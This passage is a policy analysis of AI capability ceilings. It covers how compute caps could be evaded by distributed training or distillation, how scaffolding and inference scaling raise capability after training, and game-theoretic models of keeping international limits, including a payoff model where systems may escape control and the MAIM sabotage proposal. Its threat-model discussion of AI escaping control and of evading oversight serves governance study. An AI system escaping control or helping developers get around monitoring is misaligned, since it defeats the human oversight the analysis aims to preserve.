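A cap applies to the whole training run, but inspectors look for clusters of chips. In distributed training, a developer divides one run among computers in different places, which exchange their results over a network. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the most its draft allows outside monitored facilities, would need 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Nine such clusters working together could do it in under three months if communication took no time. Communication would slow them down, but even at a third of full efficiency, about 25 clusters would be enough. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP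 in the same time would take 1,000 times as many clusters, and the purchases would be much harder to hide.

Barnett suggests that governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, lower the number of chips allowed in each, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. But lowering the chip limit would require inspectors to track more owners, and a competent adversary might disguise the traffic. Better algorithms make evasion easier because they reduce the number of sites a developer needs.

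### Limiting research computation

A company could also be allowed to train large models in principle but have little computation for developing them. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies reserve at least 70 per cent of their computation for outside customers and at least 25 per cent for published safety research, which would leave at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. That 5 per cent would have to cover training, experiments and running any AIs that do capabilities research.

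Auditors would need to distinguish customers' work from the company's own. For the safety share, they would check that the company had published the code and results, apart from approved exceptions, rather than judge whether each project was really about safety. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the whole cost of work that also benefited its competitors. However, companies may avoid safety experiments on their best models if publishing would reveal how those models work. Lifland and colleagues would start with a safety share of around 5 per cent, adjust the rules until they produced useful safety work without much progress in capabilities, and then raise the share. In their modelling, they assume that the full 25 per cent would still advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of direct research would.

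Their case for limiting research computation is partly practical. The same percentages apply to every company, so a government would find it hard to use the rule against one it disliked. A government could also begin with a temporary pause by requiring companies to spend all their computation on customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP) favours a conditional version, in which incentives to move computation from risky automated research into customer services or safety work would start only after the research passed a set threshold.

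Lifland and colleagues think fixed shares have an important weakness because most of the delay comes while AI capability is still relatively low. They would rather have the extra time later, when AI is more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. This is one reason they prefer limits based on assessed risk, if competent assessors exist.

A cap set as a fixed share of computation also restricts research less as companies buy more chips. Gan assumes that a company at full speed spends half its computation on capabilities research. Cutting that share tenfold, to 5 per cent, would slow research to a little under a third of its previous speed, given Gan's diminishing returns. But if the company's total computation doubles every six months, research will have as much computation as before the cut after about 20 months. To keep research computation constant, the government would have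 to halve the permitted share every six months, to 1.25 per cent after a year, or set the limit in FLOP instead.

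## Gains made after training: scaffolding, longer running and learning from stronger models

A training cap limits how developers make a model, but not what people do with it afterwards. They can connect it to tools, let it reason for longer, run many copies at once or train it a little further. Any of these can push a system past a capability limit that its model stayed within when tested, even if nobody trains a new large model.

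Much of the improvement comes from scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other models to work with. A minimal scaffold for programming runs each command the model writes, adds the output to the model's context and prompts it for the next command until it submits a solution.

### Compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare a tool that adds 10 points in mathematics with a prompt that adds 10 points in general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into training computation. Suppose a model trained with *C* FLOP scores *p* on a benchmark, and *p*\* with the improvement. If an unimproved model would need *C′* FLOP of training to score *p*\*, then

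compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*

If improvements made after training were equivalent to a 20-fold increase in training compute, a model trained at MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would score as well as an unimproved model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Davidson and colleagues used published results to estimate the gains and ran no experiments of their own. Most of the estimated gains were above 5. The table gives some examples.

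| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts and arithmetic | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Reasoning step by step before answering | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | 10 times |
| Searching among possible solutions, with feedback (LATS) | over 10 in programming | none | 80 times |
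| Rating 100 solutions and submitting the best | over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5% | unchanged |

Each gain applies to particular benchmarks, whereas more training improves a model at nearly everything. A calculator, for example, helps only with calculation, and Toolformer didn't get much better at translation although it could call a translation system. The figures are also for models from 2023 and earlier. Before releasing models, developers now train them to reason step by step, so a user can't add that gain again.

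### Tools and memory

More recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how much the choice of scaffold matters. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points more in its best scaffold than in its worst, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the choice of scaffold affected Opus's score more than those of Anthropic's two smaller models. The simplest scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference in scores. This matters less for a ceiling on capability than for a study of scaffold design, because users can change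 the tools too.

In programming, the choice of scaffold now seems to make little difference to success rates. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compared three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3 per cent of the variation in success, the choice of model 2.7 per cent and the task 32 per cent. In *SWE-Serve* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5 per cent of the tasks in a minimal scaffold, and slightly fewer in the scaffolds OpenAI and Anthropic made for them. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that success rates differed between scaffolds by at most 8 points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to 40-fold.

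A badly chosen scaffold can still hide much of a model's capability. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 per cent of a set of tasks in a scaffold made for programming and 34 per cent in a general one. So testers can avoid the largest errors by using a competent scaffold, at least in programming. But all these studies compared existing scaffolds, and a ceiling also has to hold with scaffolds that people invent after the test.

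Tools can supply knowledge that a developer filtered out of the training data, and memory lets a model work past the length of its context. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) used a simple form of memory in which the scaffold replaced the earlier part of the context with a summary written by the model whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens. The model could then continue for millions of tokens.

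### Longer reasoning

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that early models of this kind improved on math and science tests by as much as they would have with about 10 times more training compute, with a range from 1 to 100 times. The training and the longer reasoning each contributed a factor of roughly 3. The estimate depends on guesses about which older model each reasoning model came from. On about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, reasoning made essentially no difference.

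McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how test scores change when testers allow models more tokens. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on average, though this figure is imprecise because the researchers used only 12 of the problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert questions from many subjects, raising the limit from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. On medical questions, a limit more than 600 times as high added only 0.3 points. The gain was also 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, but testers already allowed 16 million tokens there and the researchers less than doubled that.

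Their results on hacking exercises matter more for a limit on capability. All ten models tested were still improving at the generous limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, so the tests didn't measure the most the models could do.

Gains from scaffolding can't always be separated from gains from longer running. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a scaffold that made an agent stop and report its difficulties improved its scores on puzzle games, but the agent also used more tokens. The reports may have helped mainly by making it think for longer.

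### Many attempts

A user can also run the model again. If it succeeds at a task with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in *n* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A model that succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. A test with one attempt per task would make this model look nearly incapable, but someone who runs it 50 times will usually get a solution, though they also have to recognise which answer is correct.

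A model's attempts at a task are often far from independent, because they share the same weaknesses. A model that averages 5 per cent on a set of tasks may succeed half the time on a tenth of them and never on the rest. Fifty attempts would then solve about 10 per cent of the tasks, rather than the 92 per cent expected if it had a 5 per cent chance on every task. Real models fall somewhere in between. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a model 250 attempts at each of a set of programming problems, and the share it solved rose from 15.9 per cent with one attempt to 56 per cent. With a 15.9 per cent chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them.

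Successive attempts in the same context can be even more alike. When McFadyen and colleagues let models keep submitting answers without telling them whether they were right, on four of the five benchmarks more than 90 per cent of runs ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer.

If nobody can recognise a correct answer, 50 attempts are no better than one. The user has 50 answers, and one picked at random is right 5 per cent of the time. Now suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and also a share *f* of the wrong ones. An accepted answer is correct with probability

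0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95*f*)

which is 84 per cent if the checker accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers, but only 34 per cent if it accepts 10 per cent. More attempts don't improve these figures, because they also produce more wrong answers that pass.

Brown and colleagues saw the same problem with a small model on school competition mathematics. When they increased the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. They tried to pick out the correct answers by majority vote and with models trained to score answers. Over the same range, the method that improved most raised the share of problems answered correctly only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

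Repeated attempts weaken some capability limits much more than others. An attacker trying to break into a computer can see at once whether an attempt has worked, and can keep trying as long as the failures don't alert the defenders. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would need slow and dangerous experiments to find out which of 50 protocols was right.

### Teams of agents

A scaffold can also divide a task among several copies of a model, or have one copy check another's work. This resembles joining narrow services, except that every copy may be a general model. In *Three Roles, One Model* (2026), a model with 8 billion weights acted as the main agent, summariser and corrector. This roughly doubled its success rate on everyday computer tasks to 8.9 per cent, above the 7.1 per cent of a model with 33 billion weights. Both rates are low, and dividing the work doesn't always help. Starace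 found that splitting it among a planner, an actor and a rater helped Anthropic's models on the harder questions, but not Google's or OpenAI's.

Companies can now run much larger teams of agents. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents working at once, and it found the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If 10,000 agents had run for the whole 88 hours, they would have worked for a combined total of about a century.

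OpenAI's effort doesn't show how much the teamwork added, because OpenAI also used a new model, significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with a further trained version during the effort. Its researchers also passed useful findings between groups and gave the agents a solution to a related problem that other OpenAI agents had found. But the effort was far larger than any ordinary test. OpenAI's agents wrote 1,300 times as many tokens as the highest limit that McFadyen and colleagues report, which was 100 million per attempt at a simulated attack on a computer network. Testers who can't afford runs of that size have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

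### Fine-tuning and distillation

Fine-tuning can add a new skill as well as restore one that a developer removed. In one case that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, researchers taught GPT-3 to answer questions with a web browser by training it on about 6,200 human demonstrations. This fine-tuning took about 0.01 per cent as much computation as pretraining, so a rule that covers only large training runs would not apply to it.

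The examples can also come from a stronger model, which is a form of distillation. That model may belong to a competitor. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

*The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on worked solutions from three commercial models. Its score on school mathematics problems rose from 0.76 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent when it trained only on questions and final answers. The model may mostly have learned to write out its steps, in which case part of the gain came from an ability it already had. On harder problems it reached only 12 to 16 per cent, against 11 per cent with final answers alone. *Revisiting the Capacity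 Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) also found that distillation helped in most cases, but it helped little on some reasoning tasks, even with a stronger teacher.

Distillation mostly spreads capabilities that already exist. If every developer stays below the ceiling, weaker ones can use distillation to reach it, but they have no model above it to copy. The danger is greater if one developer sells access to a model above the ceiling. Ansari notes that the EU, the UK and the US all lack an independent way to check whether developers have used distillation to get around a computation threshold.

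A model can also learn from the same model given more time to think. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a cycle in which a developer uses extra inference to improve a model's answers, trains a new version to give those answers without the extra inference, and repeats the process. The Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It became far stronger than any human player when it searched through possible moves, and played at a professional level without any search.

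When Ord wrote in October 2025, no company had visibly made this work for language models, and it was unclear whether it would. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. Models trained to imitate a scaffolded system performed worse than that system if they were the same size as the model inside it, although larger models, or ones that reasoned for longer, could narrow or close the gap. A limit on model size might therefore slow the cycle, but it wouldn't necessarily stop it, because each new version only has to beat the previous version running without extra inference, even if it can't match that version with extra inference.

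### Are these gains limited, expensive and visible?

Someone defending a ceiling on models can reply that gains made after training are expensive, level off, and require so many chips that inspectors would notice.

Some evidence suggests that the gains from running a model longer level off. Ord reports that using ten times as much inference can improve a model as much as 3 to 10 times as much pretraining would, but that the benefit often runs out after a few such steps. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP matches one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by using 10,000 times as much inference. This requires each tenfold increase in inference to be equivalent to 5.6 times as much training. If each were equivalent to only 3 times as much, the model would match one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

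McFadyen and colleagues also found that the two oldest models stopped improving earliest on FrontierMath. How much a longer run helps seems to depend partly on the model, so a ceiling on model capability should also limit the gains from longer runs. But the researchers deliberately used simple methods, and better ones may keep helping after theirs stopped.

Cost is a weaker protection. OpenAI's executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes effort in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, which any government could pay, though few individuals could. If the price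 of a given capability keeps falling 3.2-fold per year, one of the estimates in the previous section, the same work will cost about $200,000 after three years.

High running costs limit widespread use more than occasional use. Ord points out that if a system needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. That would slow the automation of a whole industry, but it would not deter somebody who needs a single answer.

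Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. That may be true of 10,000 agents, but OpenAI reports that nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. Inference is also much easier than training to spread over many sites.

Even in a monitored data centre, inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing. Ansari cites software that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody had tested it against operators who were trying to hide it. If a ceiling still let companies serve customers, inspectors would have the harder task of distinguishing thousands of agents working on one forbidden project from thousands working for ordinary customers.

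So the reply is fairly convincing about large-scale use over the next few years, but much less so about a state or a patient attacker with one valuable target.

### What the ceiling would have to cover

If these gains can push a system past the limit, the parties need to set the limit for the whole system, meaning its weights, tools, scaffold, number of copies and amount of inference. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how a model's capability varies with inference computation instead of giving a single score. A rule could then require that a system stay below the limit with, say, 100 agents and a billion tokens per project, and require a new test before a company offered more. New tools, a better scaffold or further fine-tuning would also require a new test.

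The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference into account. Ord also considers keeping a training threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and applying a lower one, such as 10²⁴, to models that have had further training to make use of long runs. This would catch more of the risky systems, but the rule would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

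A company that keeps its weights private can enforce limits on tools and tokens, and can withdraw a feature if a later test goes badly. It would still have to stop customers from splitting one project across many accounts, which could be difficult given the 24,000 accounts that Anthropic describes.

If a later test shows that an open-weight model has crossed the line, nobody can recall the copies. Before release, the developer therefore needs what Davidson and colleagues call a "safety buffer", a margin for later improvements. The parties can calculate it in training computation as well as in time horizons. Suppose they fear what an unimproved model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could do. If they expect later improvements to be worth a 10-fold increase in training computation, they should stop at 10²⁵ FLOP, and if they expect a 100-fold increase, at 10²⁴. Epoch AI's range for reasoning alone is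 1 to 100, so the parties would have to choose the buffer without knowing the right size to within a factor of 100.

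## When rivals have reason to keep to a shared limit

A shared limit lasts only while each party prefers keeping it to breaking it, however large a safety buffer they choose. The parties don't have to be friends. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin wrote in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), that the military relation between potential enemies "is not one of pure conflict and opposition". Both sides gain if they avoid an unwanted war, spend less on arms and limit the violence if war comes anyway. Schelling and Halperin treated arms control as part of military strategy, so a government could support it for selfish reasons. Two governments could likewise want a ceiling on AI while competing over everything else.

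### The security dilemma

States may fail to cooperate even when all of them are content with the status quo. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that this happens because many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies. AI presents the same problem, because a system that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's.

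Jervis compares the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt, hunters who stay together catch a stag, which each prefers to a rabbit, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each will stay if he expects the rest to stay. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so confidence in the other player is no reason to cooperate. If they play only once, both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. People who argue that limits don't last usually assume that each party gains by exceeding the limit whatever the others do, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

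Repetition can change the outcome, because each player can make its future cooperation depend on what the other does now.

### How much undetected cheating an agreement can survive

Suppose two parties decide each month whether to keep to a ceiling. Each gets *R* a month while both comply. A party that secretly exceeds the ceiling gets *T* instead, until the other party finds out after *k* months. Both then race openly from that point on, for *P* a month each. *T* is larger than *R*, which is larger than *P*. A payoff next month is worth *d* times the same payoff now, where *d* is a little below 1.

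A party that always complies gets a total of

*R* + *dR* + *d*²*R* + … = *R* / (1 − *d*)

A party that cheats gets *T* for *k* months and *P* afterwards, for a total of

[*T*(1 − *d*ᵏ) + *Pd*ᵏ] / (1 − *d*)

Complying is at least as good as cheating if the first total is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

*d*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

With *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.95, a temptation of *T* = 5 makes the right side 0.5, and the agreement can hold if cheating would be detected within about 13 months. With *T* = 20 the limit falls to about 2 months, and if *T* is above 41, even one month is too long. If the rivals are more patient, with *d* = 0.99, the limit rises to 68 months for *T* = 5 and 11 months for *T* = 20.

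Real inspectors are more likely to have some chance *m* of catching a cheater each month than a fixed delay. The condition then becomes

*m* ≥ [(1 − *d*) / *d*] × [(*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *P*)]

At *d* = 0.95, inspectors need a monthly chance of about 5 per cent when *T* = 5 and about 45 per cent when *T* = 20.

A ceiling is also less likely to last if the parties doubt that it will. If they think there is a chance *c* each month that it will collapse for some unrelated reason, *d* in the first condition becomes *d*(1 − *c*). A monthly chance of 5 per cent cuts the tolerable delay for *T* = 5 from 13 months to 6.

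This reasoning rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the parties are alike, that they know the payoffs, that the payoffs never change, and that nobody mistakes compliance for cheating. It also assumes that the victim resumes racing when it discovers cheating, and that the agreement has no known final month. If it had one, both parties would cheat in that month, so they would have no future cooperation to protect in the month before and would cheat then too, and so on back to the start. The most doubtful assumption for AI is that racing returns both parties to where they would have been without an agreement.

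### When the response comes too late

A party caught above the ceiling still has the model it built. If its lead raises its payoff after discovery from 1 to 2, the tolerable delay for *T* = 5 falls from 13 months to 7. If the lead makes open racing worth at least 3 to the cheater, the same as the payoff from mutual restraint, the threat to resume racing doesn't deter it at all.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. It makes no difference how long they expect to be neighbours, because the one who dies can't retaliate. They need a sheriff to keep the peace. A government can play something like that role for two AI companies in the same country, but two great powers have no authority above them.

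An agreement between such powers therefore has to meet a second condition:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a party needs, once it decides to defect, to gain a decisive advantage. Response time includes arguing over the evidence, deciding what to do and doing it. Suppose that detection takes three months, arguing over the evidence takes two, and restarting a halted research programme takes four. The response is then complete after nine months, which leaves three months to spare if the breakout time is a year but is too late if it is six months, even though the repeated game with *T* = 5 would have tolerated 13 months of cheating.

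Powell (2006) finds that large, rapid shifts in power underlie all the commitment problems Fearon describes. That is a reason to worry about overhang, which keeps shortening breakout time while a ceiling holds. Jervis suggests dividing a large agreement into small steps, so that neither side can gain much by cheating on any one of them. This helps if capability grows smoothly, but not if slightly exceeding the limit can lead to a sudden jump in capability.

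Scholars disagree about whether any AI could give its owner a decisive advantage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not make a first strike reliable against a well-prepared nuclear power. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect them from networks, and the attacker could never test its plan. If Fearon is right, breakout between nuclear powers may take a very long time or never happen, and the repeated game is a better guide than the gunslingers. But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that a state might attack because it fears a disarming strike that is in fact impossible. Jervis recounts a similar disagreement among American advisers about the hydrogen bomb. Some thought the United States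 could safely let the Soviet Union build one first, while others expected catastrophe.

### More rivals and better information

If the limit fails, the parties are back in a race, and the danger depends partly on how careless the race makes them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

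If nobody knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = μ / (*en*)

so more teams and more enmity both reduce safety. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader needs only to stay ahead of the second team, and it cuts its safety further the closer that team is. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 2, calculated from the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive.

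| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

One exception is when capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. Additional teams then slightly reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

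In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now publish scores on the same benchmarks, so the last column is probably closer to their situation. That doesn't make secrecy a good policy, because teams in the model can't choose to stop, and a ceiling can't hold unless the parties can see who is complying. Disclosing progress may intensify the race before there is an agreement, but could help keep an agreement in force once there is one.

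Sarah Kreps disagrees, at least about states. In the volume with Fearon's chapter, she argues that the main danger is a long period in which rivals can't tell how far the others have got, and that a faster, more transparent race could be safer. She is concerned with wars that start through miscalculation, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out, so both effects could be real. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, reports that competition is already leading companies to cut corners on safety, as the model would predict.

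### Inspections that reveal too much

In the repeated game, better detection has no downside. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) starts from the fact that inspectors also learn things they weren't sent to find. For example, an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may learn how to attack it.

In their model, one state might arm and another monitors it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack, or build up its own arms, than keep the deal. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides, although both would be better off with a deal. The only deals left are those that each side can check from outside, with satellites and spies.

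The size of the gap depends on what inspectors have to check. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which takes a few large plants, with a ban on turning it into weapons, which a state could do quickly at any of many military bases. The second ban would need far more intrusive inspection. A limit on the number of very large AI data centres resembles the first, since satellites can spot them. A limit on what their chips do is closer to the second, because inspectors might have to see training methods, customers' data or military projects running on the same machines.

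Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely mixed. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones. A capability ceiling avoids part of this problem because it applies to any system above the limit, whoever uses it. Inspectors would still need access to places where companies and armies keep secrets.

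One of Coe and Vaynman's results seems to contradict the condition on breakout time. They prove that a deal is always possible if inspection reveals nothing except cheating, however great the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. They reason that with perfect monitoring, the monitoring state learns of cheating at once and takes as long to respond as it would have without a deal, so the deal leaves it no worse off.

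This is true only if the deal leaves a state's ability to respond intact. A state that has kept to an AI ceiling for three years may have dispersed its researchers and let its methods fall behind, so it would respond more slowly than if it had never agreed. It could keep a team and a data centre ready, but that would also shorten its breakout time and alarm the other side, recreating the security dilemma.

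Coe and Vaynman also find that a limit above zero needs less monitoring than a complete ban. A few hidden weapons matter less to a state whose rival openly has a hundred. Similarly, a limit on AI capability that allows both sides strong systems may reduce what either gains by slightly exceeding it.

### If the system endangers its builder

So far the cheater has only gained from exceeding the ceiling. Now suppose that each system above the line has a chance *q* of escaping control, independently of any other, and that an escape is worth −10 to everybody. The other payoffs stay at *R* = 3, *T* = 5 and *P* = 1, and a party that holds back while its rival builds successfully gets −2. The expected payoffs are then

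building alone: 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 5 − 15*q*

holding back while the rival builds: −2(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = −2 − 8*q*

both building: (1 − *q*)² − 10[1 − (1 − *q*)²] = 11(1 − *q*)² − 10

Mutual restraint is still worth 3. Comparing these values gives three different games.

| Chance of escape | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival builds | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Build | Build | Prisoner's dilemma |
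| 13% to 27% | Hold back | Build | Stag hunt |
| Above 27% | Hold back | Hold back | No temptation to build |

The boundaries between the games depend on the invented payoffs, but the order of the games is informative. When the danger is moderate, neither party wants to cheat on a rival who complies, but each still builds if it expects the other to. Only when the danger is larger does each prefer to hold back even if the other builds. If falling behind were worth 0 instead of −2, then at a danger between 9 and 13 per cent each party would want to be the only builder but would rather hold back than be the second. This is the game of Chicken, and Jervis warns that it rewards whoever convinces the other side that it won't back down.

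Fearon thinks that two states in a stag hunt should be able to solve it by talking. Jervis is less confident, because one party may fear that the other misunderstands the situation or can't control itself. Jervis's worry seems more apt for AI, because the belief that matters is private and concerns a danger that nobody has yet seen. The problem also gets worse as the number of developers grows. If each of ten developers independently has a 90 per cent chance of recognising the danger, the chance that all ten do is only about 35 per cent.

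Suppose only one side is worried. Party A thinks that any system above the limit has a 20 per cent chance of escaping, and party B thinks the chance is zero. B builds regardless of what A does. By A's own estimate, holding back is then worth −3.6 and building −2.96, so A builds too, adding a second system that it considers dangerous. If A puts the chance at 30 per cent, it holds back and B takes the lead. The limit fails in both cases. To prevent this, an agreement needs as much inspection to deter B as it would if there were no danger. B can also demand concessions for agreeing, because A has more to lose from a race.

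A would do better to change B's mind, but B has reason to be suspicious, because a rival that wanted to get ahead would also say that the technology is too dangerous to build. In Fearon's account, such warnings carry little information unless the speaker gives something up by making them. A could stop first, which is more believable because it means giving up its lead, or publish experiments that B can repeat. The experiments seem preferable, since B doesn't have to trust A and A can keep its lead.

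Some researchers argue that governments should already see a race as a mistake. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They conclude that such a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Even if they are right, only the parts of this argument that a government believes will restrain it.

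### Sabotage as a substitute for agreement

A state that can't get an agreement could threaten to sabotage its rival's AI project. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence system based on such threats, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM against critics. They expect states to consider sabotage anyway, because a rival with sole control of superintelligence could dominate everyone else. They want governments to make the threats more orderly by discussing red lines, escalating in steps and leaving AI projects visible and vulnerable. They most stress a red line against AIs developing the next generation of AI without human involvement.

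Fearon's model of preventive war helps explain why such a threat might be believable. Suppose that a rising state's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ now and *p*₂ next period. War would cost its rival an amount *w*, measured in units of everything the two dispute in one period. Ignoring cases where the rising state could already demand everything, attacking now is rational for the rival if

*dp*₂ − *p*₁ > *w*(1 − *d*)²

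With *d* = 0.95, *w* = 1 and a rise from 50 to 90 per cent, the left side is 0.355 and the right side is 0.0025. The declining state fights because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, and the rising state can't credibly promise to be generous. Fearon adds that the rising state may gain by limiting its own new strength if that prevents the declining state from attacking. Even the leader in AI therefore has a selfish reason to accept a ceiling.

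Sabotage could delay a defector and so lengthen its breakout time, but only if someone notices the project early enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that noticing it is harder than the proposal assumes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from MIRI, points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model and weak enough to let rival governments watch and disrupt the project. Hendrycks and Khoja report David Abecassis's objection that fully automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most projections give months to years, and that if progress were faster, states could agree on an earlier red line. An earlier line would help, but it would also forbid more of what companies already want to do.

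Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a rival can approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague red lines can still deter. For example, the United States has never specified exactly what would trigger a nuclear response, yet nobody has shut down its power grid by cyberattack. But a nationwide blackout is a single, obvious event, whereas a company can hand over its research to AI one task at a time.

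Another objection, made in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) and quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, is that stopping voluntarily leaves a state about as badly off as losing its project to sabotage. If so, a state with any chance of escaping sabotage should continue its project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would also have to pay to protect the project and would face further escalation. They argue that slowing the project is useful even if the threat doesn't stop it. An attack on data centres would also destroy machines that serve ordinary customers, so sabotage probably does leave a state worse off than stopping.

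But an attacker that threatens more damage also risks more severe retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 US policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war, and the United States might expect that and keep building.

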